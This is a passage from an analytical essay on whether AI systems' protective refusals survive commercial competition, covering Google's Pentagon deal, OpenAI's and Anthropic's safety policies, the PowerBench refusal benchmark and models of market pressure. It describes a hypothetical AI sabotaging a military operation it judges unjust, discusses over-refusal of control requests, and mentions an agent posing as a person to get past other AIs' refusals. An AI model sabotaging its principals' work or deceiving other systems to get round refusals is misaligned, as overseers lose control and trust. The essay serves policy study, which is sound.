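In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that about 600 employees signed a letter against the deal before it became official and that the total later reached around 1,000, but this time management did not give way. Former and current staff told Nolan that layoffs had weakened them and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise.

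By then Google could truthfully say that refusing would not keep AI out of classified systems, because OpenAI and xAI had already signed similar terms. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also agreed to them by early May. This looks like one of Glover's spirals, since each signature made the replaceability argument more convincing to companies that had not yet signed. But the companies also wanted the business and feared the treatment Anthropic had received, so they might have signed anyway.

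Google's contract says that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, also said that Google must remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants. Those safeguards presumably include a trained refusal to help with lawful surveillance, so Google would have to remove the refusal once an official complained about it.

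Google's 2018 withdrawal from Maven still had some influence in 2026. That March, the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of the withdrawal and thought it might "bow out again". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) quotes the report and believes that a legal brief by AI researchers supporting Anthropic added to the hesitation. Turner had recruited signatories for the brief at Google. Google signed about two months after OpenAI, but it is impossible to say how much of that gap was due to distrust.

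Turner, a research scientist, campaigned against the deal inside the company and resigned over it. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the limits he proposed and that xAI would still have supplied its models. But he argues that an early refusal by Google might have led OpenAI and Anthropic to take a common position. Nobody can test this now, but he has identified a real gap in the replaceability argument, which treats rivals' choices as fixed and ignores a company's influence on them.

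Turner also rejects a form of George's reasoning used by senior colleagues, who hoped to do more good by keeping "a seat at the table". He asks when they would ever win a binding limit by staying if they could not win even one in this contract. The challenge is fair, although Turner concedes that they may have prevented something worse. People who stay also sometimes do stop a project. Google, for example, withdrew from a competition to supply drone technology after an ethics review.

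### Guidance on help that is available elsewhere

AI makers' guidance treats the availability of help elsewhere as relevant, but not as a general excuse. Claude's constitution lists how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available as one factor in judging a risky request. Withholding a fact found in any library protects almost nobody. Under the constitution, Claude should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group, which is close to treating each answer as a policy.

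The factor applies better to information than to work. A working claims system without appeals cannot be looked up in a library, so another company or AI would have to build it. The manager's claim that a rival would build it is a prediction about someone else's choice.

Anthropic also tells Claude always to be willing to say what it can't help with, so that users can look for help elsewhere. This is mainly meant to protect users from businesses that restrict what Claude may discuss, but it also makes it easier for a manager whose request Claude refuses to find another supplier. Anthropic accepts this, asking Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", who declines to take part but doesn't secretly obstruct the work. Anthropic has made a version of the replaceability argument about its own existence, reasoning that safety-focused companies should be at the frontier of AI if others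 will be there anyway.

In at least one area, OpenAI has rejected the excuse that people could get the same thing elsewhere. The 2025 edition of its Model Spec barred models from revealing private information about people even if it was available online. A list of someone's addresses and daily habits can be dangerous even if each item is public, because a stalker might not make the effort to compile it. Similarly, a manager might abolish appeals if an AI offered to do it in an afternoon, but not if the manager had to find a new supplier first. OpenAI's red lines against eroding civic participation also contain no exception for work that a rival would do.

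### When the argument holds

Refusing achieves nothing if a substitute is immediate, does equally harmful work and attracts no more attention than the original would have. It does harm if the substitute is also worse. The cases differ on all of these points:

| Refusal | How soon could someone else take over? | How would the substitute compare? | Who would learn of the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
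| George and the weapons laboratory | At once | More zealous | A few colleagues |
| Google and Project Maven | Google's algorithms stayed in use; the new map took about six months to pilot | Poor at first, later very capable, with a more willing supplier | The public |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon's terms | Up to six months | Fewer or weaker limits | The public and the courts |
| An AI and the benefits manager | Minutes to find a willing model, longer to install a system | Probably about as good | Perhaps only the manager |

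The argument is strongest for George and the benefits manager, whose cases are private and who have substitutes readily available. If a single agency is determined to abolish appeals, a refusal may well only move the work elsewhere. This is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to prevent gradual disempowerment through refusals, because so much of that disempowerment would consist of routine work like this.

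But even here it doesn't follow that the AI should build the system as ordered. Williams admits that examples like George's arbitrarily limit the choices, and the replaceability argument also limits them, to compliance or refusal. The AI could offer to automate the claims but keep the appeals. Some managers would accept that to avoid having to look elsewhere.

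## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

AI developers' own safety policies include a version of the argument that if they hold back, someone less careful will go ahead anyway. Under its policy, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, then dropped the promise in 2026, partly because rivals might not pause too.

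These policies deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons, not with benefits offices. But they show how competition affects a developer's voluntary restraint, and whether the developer tells anyone when it changes its mind.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

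There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because safeguards against biological weapons also hinder honest biologists and protect few people if an attacker can get the same help from another company.

But OpenAI decides whether it has met most of these conditions, and it is easy to be more protective than a careless rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon and a rival's stopped 20%, to use invented numbers, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 25% and still be the more protective of the two. Only the limit on overall risk would prevent this, and that limit weakens with every careless release, because one more unprotected model adds little danger when attackers already have several.

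Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the whole document, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI still uses the framework alongside its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers how the company meets Californian and European law. OpenAI calls the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company plans to keep developing that framework, so the clause could become stricter or looser.

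OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A claims system without appeals falls far short of that threshold. If OpenAI trained its models to stop objecting to such systems, the clause would not require it to tell the public. A similar clause for disempowering instructions would offer little protection, because some rival's model would probably already carry them out.

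### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and the July 2026 edition is the ninth. The first edition, from September 2023, consisted largely of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would need matching safeguards, and it would pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time.

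Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the promise always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, in October 2024, extended it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore made its promise depend on what rivals did 16 months before dropping it.

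In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. That month it also narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risks. That may be right, but a developer that writes its own standard can always narrow it just before having to meet it.

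The third version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and separated what it would do regardless of rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved protection against theft by foreign governments to its recommendations for the industry. In return, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

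Anthropic's main reason was that a careful developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. These results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to implement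 alone.

Anthropic conceded that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead. It had also found the 2025 safeguards manageable. So it kept the restraints already in place and gave up others that might have become burdensome later.

### What critics made of the change

The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* lists a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct the many people who had understood the promise to pause as binding.

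They also argue that the promise was useful even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. Releasing a model without the required safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation, while a pause would have warned governments that the danger was serious. A report that describes the risk as unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and could now weaken theirs without adding the new reports.

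Williams and Freund came to see the revision more favourably, because a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to find that the model has not crossed it. They would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. But they think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if competition is the real obstacle.

The policy still includes three promises that depend on competitors:

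| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, while it still has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument for their own | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
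| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could do or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. The promise to delay while in the lead will rarely apply if the top companies stay close together, and a single careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise to match the others. The promise to copy a better safeguard is the most likely to have an effect, because it doesn't require everyone to agree. A rival that found a cheap way to keep appeals in claims systems could also set an example, although the policy covers only catastrophic risks.

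### The delay of November 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reported, however, that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, in both cases after incidents involving their models.

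In September Amodei called for slower improvement in AI's abilities, so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented them as a start on rules he wants for the whole industry:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
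- It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. No incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so no such promise required it to hold back the model.

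Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay.

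Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic, with access similar to employees', might be able to answer this.

### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group estimates that the waiting period would cause a longer delay, as do Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

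| Step | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
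| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The forecasters modelled the training delay as a six-week postponement of one pretraining run, with the rest of Anthropic's research continuing. Researchers can still look for better methods in those weeks and use them when training starts in January. What they lose is mainly the extra help the new model would have given them. If, to take an invented figure, the new model would have made research 6% faster, having it six weeks late would cost

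42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

This arithmetic is far simpler than the AI Futures model, but it shows how a delay of weeks can shrink to days. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. But Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

The two sets of estimates are not independent, since Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. That model's forecasts are very uncertain, and the figures for the 14-day wait assume that the developer keeps waiting 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress. They also measure only when a capability arrives. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days.

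In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Häggström objects that Anthropic won't wait that long unless its competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do. Amodei rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

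Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's precautions. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also argues that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic encourages rivals to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its precautions.

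### A disposition is cheaper to keep and easier to remove

A protective disposition costs much less than a pause. A pause delays the product for every customer, while an objection to abolishing appeals affects only the customers who ask to abolish them. In the invented example of a maker with a thousand customers like the benefits agency, refusals cost 0.2% of yearly revenue. A maker can afford that without knowing what its rivals will do, so the main argument against one company pausing on its own has much less force against a protective disposition.

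But a maker can also remove a disposition more quietly. Anthropic's scaling policy requires it to publish each new version of the policy, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. That is how outsiders learned that Anthropic had removed the promise to pause. Hundreds of employees would notice if a planned training run did not start. A little extra training to make a model object less often to lawful orders would attract no such attention, and the published description of the model's values could stay the same. Customers like the benefits manager would probably notice only that the model had become more useful.

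Anthropic plans to keep records of all its important development work and have AI search them for training that departs from Claude's public constitution. This could catch an employee who weakened Claude's disposition to refuse disempowering instructions without permission, but it would not stop the company's leaders from rewriting the constitution.

A developer could follow the public acknowledgement in OpenAI's clause by promising to announce any change meant to make its models object less to disempowering instructions. Researchers could check this by sending each new public version the same set of requests, including one to abolish a city's benefit appeals. They would still miss a version the developer altered for a single government customer.

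## Whether protective dispositions can survive when only some developers adopt them

A developer could keep every promise about its model's dispositions and still lose customers to rivals that made no such promises. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that companies should put more effort into choosing how their AI systems behave. They see the main objection as the claim that such competition, together with human instruction, will override whatever character a company chooses today, where "character" means an AI's stable dispositions, whether these come from training, the system prompt or filters on its output.

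Competition could remove protective dispositions in two ways. Companies that need profits and satisfied users might all end up with AI that helps as much as possible, refuses nothing in settings such as the military, and perhaps flatters its users. Or they might let each customer choose the AI's character, and a benefits manager who wants a claims system with no appeal step would choose one that doesn't object. Even if the dispositions stay in the product, they may not work, because a user determined to gain power will ignore the AI's objections or tell it to behave differently. Character also matters less when the user can check the result, and the manager can easily check whether the finished system has an appeal step.

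Better alignment techniques would not remove the competitive disadvantage of good behaviour, as Carlsmith (2025) explains in the talk *Can goodness compete?*. They would make it easier to get an AI to pursue chosen values, but part of the disadvantage comes from the values themselves. A company that could train its AI perfectly would still be at a disadvantage if its AI refused to lie and its rivals' AI did not. A protective disposition also puts a company at a disadvantage, because it makes an AI decline work that somebody will pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies may have too little incentive to prevent harm to third parties, and that evidence is limited on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

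MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures narrow companies' choices considerably, but they give four reasons to think that important choices remain.

### Differences that competition has not removed

Their first reason is that competition constrains companies only loosely. Companies with very different cultures succeed, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok already behave differently. Probably only a handful of companies will lead the development of powerful AI, and at the crucial time there may be just one, with no close rival to take its customers. If progress becomes very rapid, the market may not have time to eliminate traits that reduce profits only slightly.

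*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help with shifting power, none of which involved openly illegal methods. On average, the models refused 23.6% of power grabs, in which the user takes power from someone else, and 14.5% of what the paper calls disempowerment requests, in which someone else loses power but the user gains none. They refused 13.8% of power grabs against an individual, but 41.3% of those against a whole society.

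The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The control requests in this table don't shift anyone's power, but a cautious AI might decline them for other reasons, as with dark fiction.

| Model | Power grabs refused | Control requests refused | Share of the 24 models' OpenRouter requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 53.1% | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 31.8% | 3.3% |
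| GLM-5.2 | 34.9% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.2% | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.2% | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 2.1% | 9.0% |

Weighted by each model's share of requests, the average across all 24 models is about 20% for power grabs, only slightly below the unweighted figure. It would be close to zero if users had all moved to the most compliant models. Wide differences between models have therefore persisted in the market so far, although most OpenRouter users probably never make such requests and choose models for other reasons.

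These refusals may not reflect a protective disposition, however. Models that refused many power grabs also tended to refuse many control requests, so some of them may be cautious about everything. But refusals of control requests did not increase with the number of people affected, which suggests that the models react to something specific about taking power from a society. Developers have good commercial reasons to reduce over-refusal, and if they do it crudely, they could remove useful refusals along with the pointless ones.

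*Blind Refusal* (2026) found similarly wide differences in how often models help users get around unjust or absurd rules. When the authority behind a rule was illegitimate, Grok 4 helped 70% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 helped 54% of the time, and one version of GPT-5.4 helped only 7% of the time. Such refusals can weaken people's position against an institution, for example when a claimant wants help getting around a senseless benefits rule. Grok 4 was the most permissive model in this test, but a later Grok was the strictest in PowerBench, so a product's reputation for permissiveness is a poor guide to how it will treat disempowering instructions.

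A sceptic could answer that AI companies are still using investors' money to compete for a fast-growing market, and will lose this freedom when growth slows. If so, the differences between models should shrink, which researchers could detect by repeating tests like PowerBench. They would also need to test longer conversations and models that reason before answering, because Martorell and colleagues sent single messages with reasoning turned off. A preliminary check of eight models found fewer refusals with reasoning turned on.

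Instructions also leave an AI some discretion, because people often don't know exactly what they want. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of someone who asks an AI how to vote and would be happy with many kinds of answer. The benefits manager may only want to save money, and might accept a plan that shortens the forms and keeps the appeals. If the council has already decided to cut the appeals staff, the AI has much less influence over the result.

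### How quickly a disadvantage adds up

The second reason is that some restraint costs a company almost nothing. An AI that encourages users to reflect on their values may mildly annoy them, but few would switch products over it. Constitutional crises are so rare that an AI's behaviour in them hardly affects sales.

Even a small cost could eventually ruin a company if it recurred every year. Let a restrained maker's odds be its market share divided by the share of all its rivals. If restraint makes it grow more slowly than they do by a rate *g* each year, then

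odds after *t* years = odds today × *e*^(−*gt*)

The odds halve every 0.69 / *g* years. That is about 35 years if restraint costs 2% of growth a year, and about 3.5 years if it costs 20%. A maker that starts with a fifth of the market would have these shares later:

| Growth lost each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 17% | 12% |
| 20% | 8% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |

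AI markets can change much faster than this. By Apptopia's estimates, ChatGPT's odds among chatbot apps halved in about eight months during 2025. A 2% disadvantage would be hard to notice among changes of that size, and one good new model could make up for years of it. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three model releases and found that customers adopt improved models quickly and that the increase in demand levels off within a few weeks.

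MacAskill and Davidson have in mind an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development so much that a great deal is decided within a few years. A developer losing 2% of growth a year would still be an important supplier at the end of such a period. But gradual disempowerment could take decades, which would give competition more time to eliminate restrained products. A 20% disadvantage would be serious in either case.

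The true cost of refusals is unknown. In the earlier invented example of a maker with a thousand customers, refusals cost 0.2% of revenue a year. If that reduced growth by the same amount, the odds would take about 350 years to halve. A cost near 20% is more plausible if a government excludes the maker from a large market, or if its AI requires slow human review in work where speed matters.

Counting only the customers who leave would also understate the developer's losses, because customers who stay may spend less. A company whose AI insists on human review may lose business to a competitor whose AI does not, leaving it less money to spend on AI.

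A provider does not necessarily invest less in safety when its customers have alternatives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells AI to other firms. If those firms can also use a rival or an open-weight model, the provider has to charge less, but its safety investment stays the same. With several providers, this result holds only if customers have some difficulty switching. Otherwise, the providers cut prices until none gains anything from serving customers, and they leave the market.

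This is encouraging for safety work that customers value, such as preventing dangerous mistakes, but less so for a protective disposition, because the benefits manager would see an AI that insists on appeals as a worse product.

### Expectations that could last

MacAskill and Davidson's third reason is that people's expectations of AI depend partly on the AI they have already used. Users may be horrified when an AI helps with something unethical if earlier products had ethical commitments, but may see AI as a mere tool if those products did anything legal. Companies will build what users expect. Public opinion on such questions can change a great deal, as it did on nuclear power and the pesticide DDT. Employees may also resist changing how they train models, and each generation of AI will help develop the next.

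Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that AI should act for society's benefit without being asked, as a city planner might warn of a flood risk that nobody had mentioned. It says companies should defend this expectation against competitive pressure, and warns that the behaviour may be hard to add later, once users are accustomed to AI without it.

Earlier commitments have a mixed record. Google kept its pledge on weapons and surveillance for more than six years, and Anthropic kept its promise to pause for more than two, but both gave them up under competitive pressure. Agencies' expectations could also work against restraint. If most agencies first use AI that carries out every lawful order, they will design their offices around it, and an AI that objects will seem defective to them. When only some developers adopt protective dispositions, the products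 that gain the most users early may set the lasting expectation.

A more optimistic view is that competition can produce good values. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, Millidge (2025) argues that human values are not arbitrary and arose from evolutionary competition. Carlsmith discusses the related idea that cooperation and friendship may survive because they are useful, but points out that people often aren't kind to the weak. That is a serious problem for benefits claimants, because the agency has little to gain from treating them well once they lose their appeals.

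### Terms agreed before a crisis

Governments will make demands about how AI behaves once it can threaten them. MacAskill and Davidson's fourth reason for optimism is that companies could help to settle these demands in advance. Under their "compromise alignment", a broad coalition of powerful groups would agree on acceptable rules, ideally with a way to verify that each company's AI follows them. In their military scenario, an AI sabotages an operation it considers unjust and is replaced by an obedient rival. Agreed rules might have kept it in use. In the alternative version, both political parties have helped write clear public rules on when the AI will assist the military, and the AI helps with the operation and stays in use.

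Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how fragile contractual limits on AI use can be. The Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 and by that autumn was asking for terms that allowed wider use. Rules with bipartisan support might last longer, but a new administration could still reject them.

Governments would also want evidence that an AI treats them fairly. Martorell and colleagues tested this by swapping the nationalities in otherwise identical disempowerment requests. The odds that a model would refuse were 17% lower when the United States or an ally stood to lose power than when China or one of its allies did. The refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points, but a government that learned of the bias might still distrust the models.

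Unpopular refusals can survive competition when a government wants them. Martorell and colleagues cite Pan and Xu's finding that Chinese models refuse questions politically sensitive in China far more often than other models do. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have nevertheless gained many users abroad, probably because most of those users seldom ask such questions.

However, these refusals protect the government's control over people, not people's control over it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) links them to theories of how authoritarian states control information. A settlement among powerful groups could have the same weakness. MacAskill and Davidson point out that the US government won't want an AI that would ever try to overthrow it, and that China's leaders won't want foreign military AI that helps to overthrow the Communist Party. A settlement could satisfy both governments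 without giving benefits claimants anything.

### One willing provider is enough

A restrained product can stay in business without preventing the harm it was meant to prevent. Even if its maker has 90% of the market, the benefits manager can still go to another developer for a system without appeals. *Demand for LLMs* also discusses customers who use several providers at once, who can easily send only the refused jobs elsewhere.

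Suppose that each of *n* providers independently refuses an instruction with a probability of 0.9. Then

chance that at least one complies = 1 − 0.9^*n*

If each provider independently refuses 90% of the time, a user who can try five providers has a 41% chance of finding a willing one, and a user who can try ten has a 65% chance. Refusal rates today are far below 90%. Martorell and colleagues found a 41.3% refusal rate for power grabs against a society, and at that rate a user who could try five independent providers would find a willing one about 99% of the time.

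Real providers are not independent, and they are not all equally capable. With ten providers that each refuse 90% of the time, the result depends heavily on how they differ:

| Assumption | Chance that at least one capable provider complies |
|---|---|
| All ten decide independently | 65% |
| All ten make the same decision in half of cases and decide independently in the rest | 38% |
| Only three of the ten can do the work, and they decide independently | 27% |
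| All ten always make the same decision | 10% |

Shared norms can therefore prevent much more harm than independent decisions at the same refusal rate. They could also raise the rate itself. If all ten providers refused 99% of the time, the chance that at least one complied would be only about 10%, even if they decided independently. But if one capable provider always complies, the chance is 100% whatever the other nine do.

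Developers could try to build shared norms voluntarily. One suggestion in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, was that developers form a jointly owned insurance company through which they set minimum standards and police one another. Carlsmith is optimistic about agreements to end races that every participant would prefer to avoid. Such agreements won't work with a competitor that values growth for its own sake, and a developer that attracts customers by promising obedience would have little reason to join. Rules binding all developers would remove the disadvantage of restraint, though Carlsmith warns that limiting competition can lead to tyranny or stagnation.

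Forethought argues that an AI's refusals help good actors more than bad ones. When only some developers' AIs refuse, this is true only to the extent that the alternatives are worse, slower or more expensive.

### Where restraint is most likely to last

A developer with the best model can refuse more instructions before customers leave, because they would have to accept a worse product. Its refusals also prevent harm until a rival's model can do the same work, but open models trail the best closed ones by only months, and routine claims processing doesn't require the best model.

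A lead can also make rivals less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which offered a way to catch up. They responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Real companies have laws and reputations to consider, so the game is only suggestive. But if companies behave similarly, a restrained leader could keep its own safeguards while its rivals drop theirs.

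When an AI is hard to replace, its maker benefits more reliably than claimants do. An agency that has built its records and payments around one AI will hesitate to replace it over a single refusal. But if that AI refuses to delete the step that lets claimants appeal, the agency can keep it and use another AI to delete the step, unless the first maker's software or contract prevents this.

Customers who value restraint can pay for it, as the consumers who supported Anthropic against the Pentagon did on a small scale. The most useful customers would be those who need protection from the people instructing the AI. A city council, for example, might buy an AI with a protective disposition so that its benefits agency could not abolish appeals without the council's knowledge. It matters who chooses the AI, as it does with auditors and rating agencies. If the council chooses it and forbids the agency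 to use another, restraint helps sell the product and protects claimants.

A developer loses little if its AI refuses only in rare situations, and a user whose AI refuses in a sudden crisis may have no time to find a substitute. MacAskill and Davidson recall that in August 1991, Soviet coup plotters ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed. An AI that refused a similar order could matter as much, but a government that foresaw this might keep an obedient model ready and use it to replace every copy of the AI that refused. This is much easier than replacing an army's soldiers.

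Refusals may prevent the most harm in projects that need many AI systems to cooperate. If a project requires ten systems from different makers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, there is only a 35% chance that none will refuse. AI systems may also refuse one another more often than they refuse people, though an agent could avoid this by posing as a person. Among PowerBench requests with both a human and an AI-agent version, models refused 30% of power grabs when the user was an AI agent, compared with 22% when the user was human.

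One compliant maker could also supply all ten systems, in which case their number would make no difference. A single benefits agency can probably run its whole claims process on one supplier's software. A national government would find it harder to abolish appeals in thousands of offices if those offices and the courts had bought their AI from different makers.
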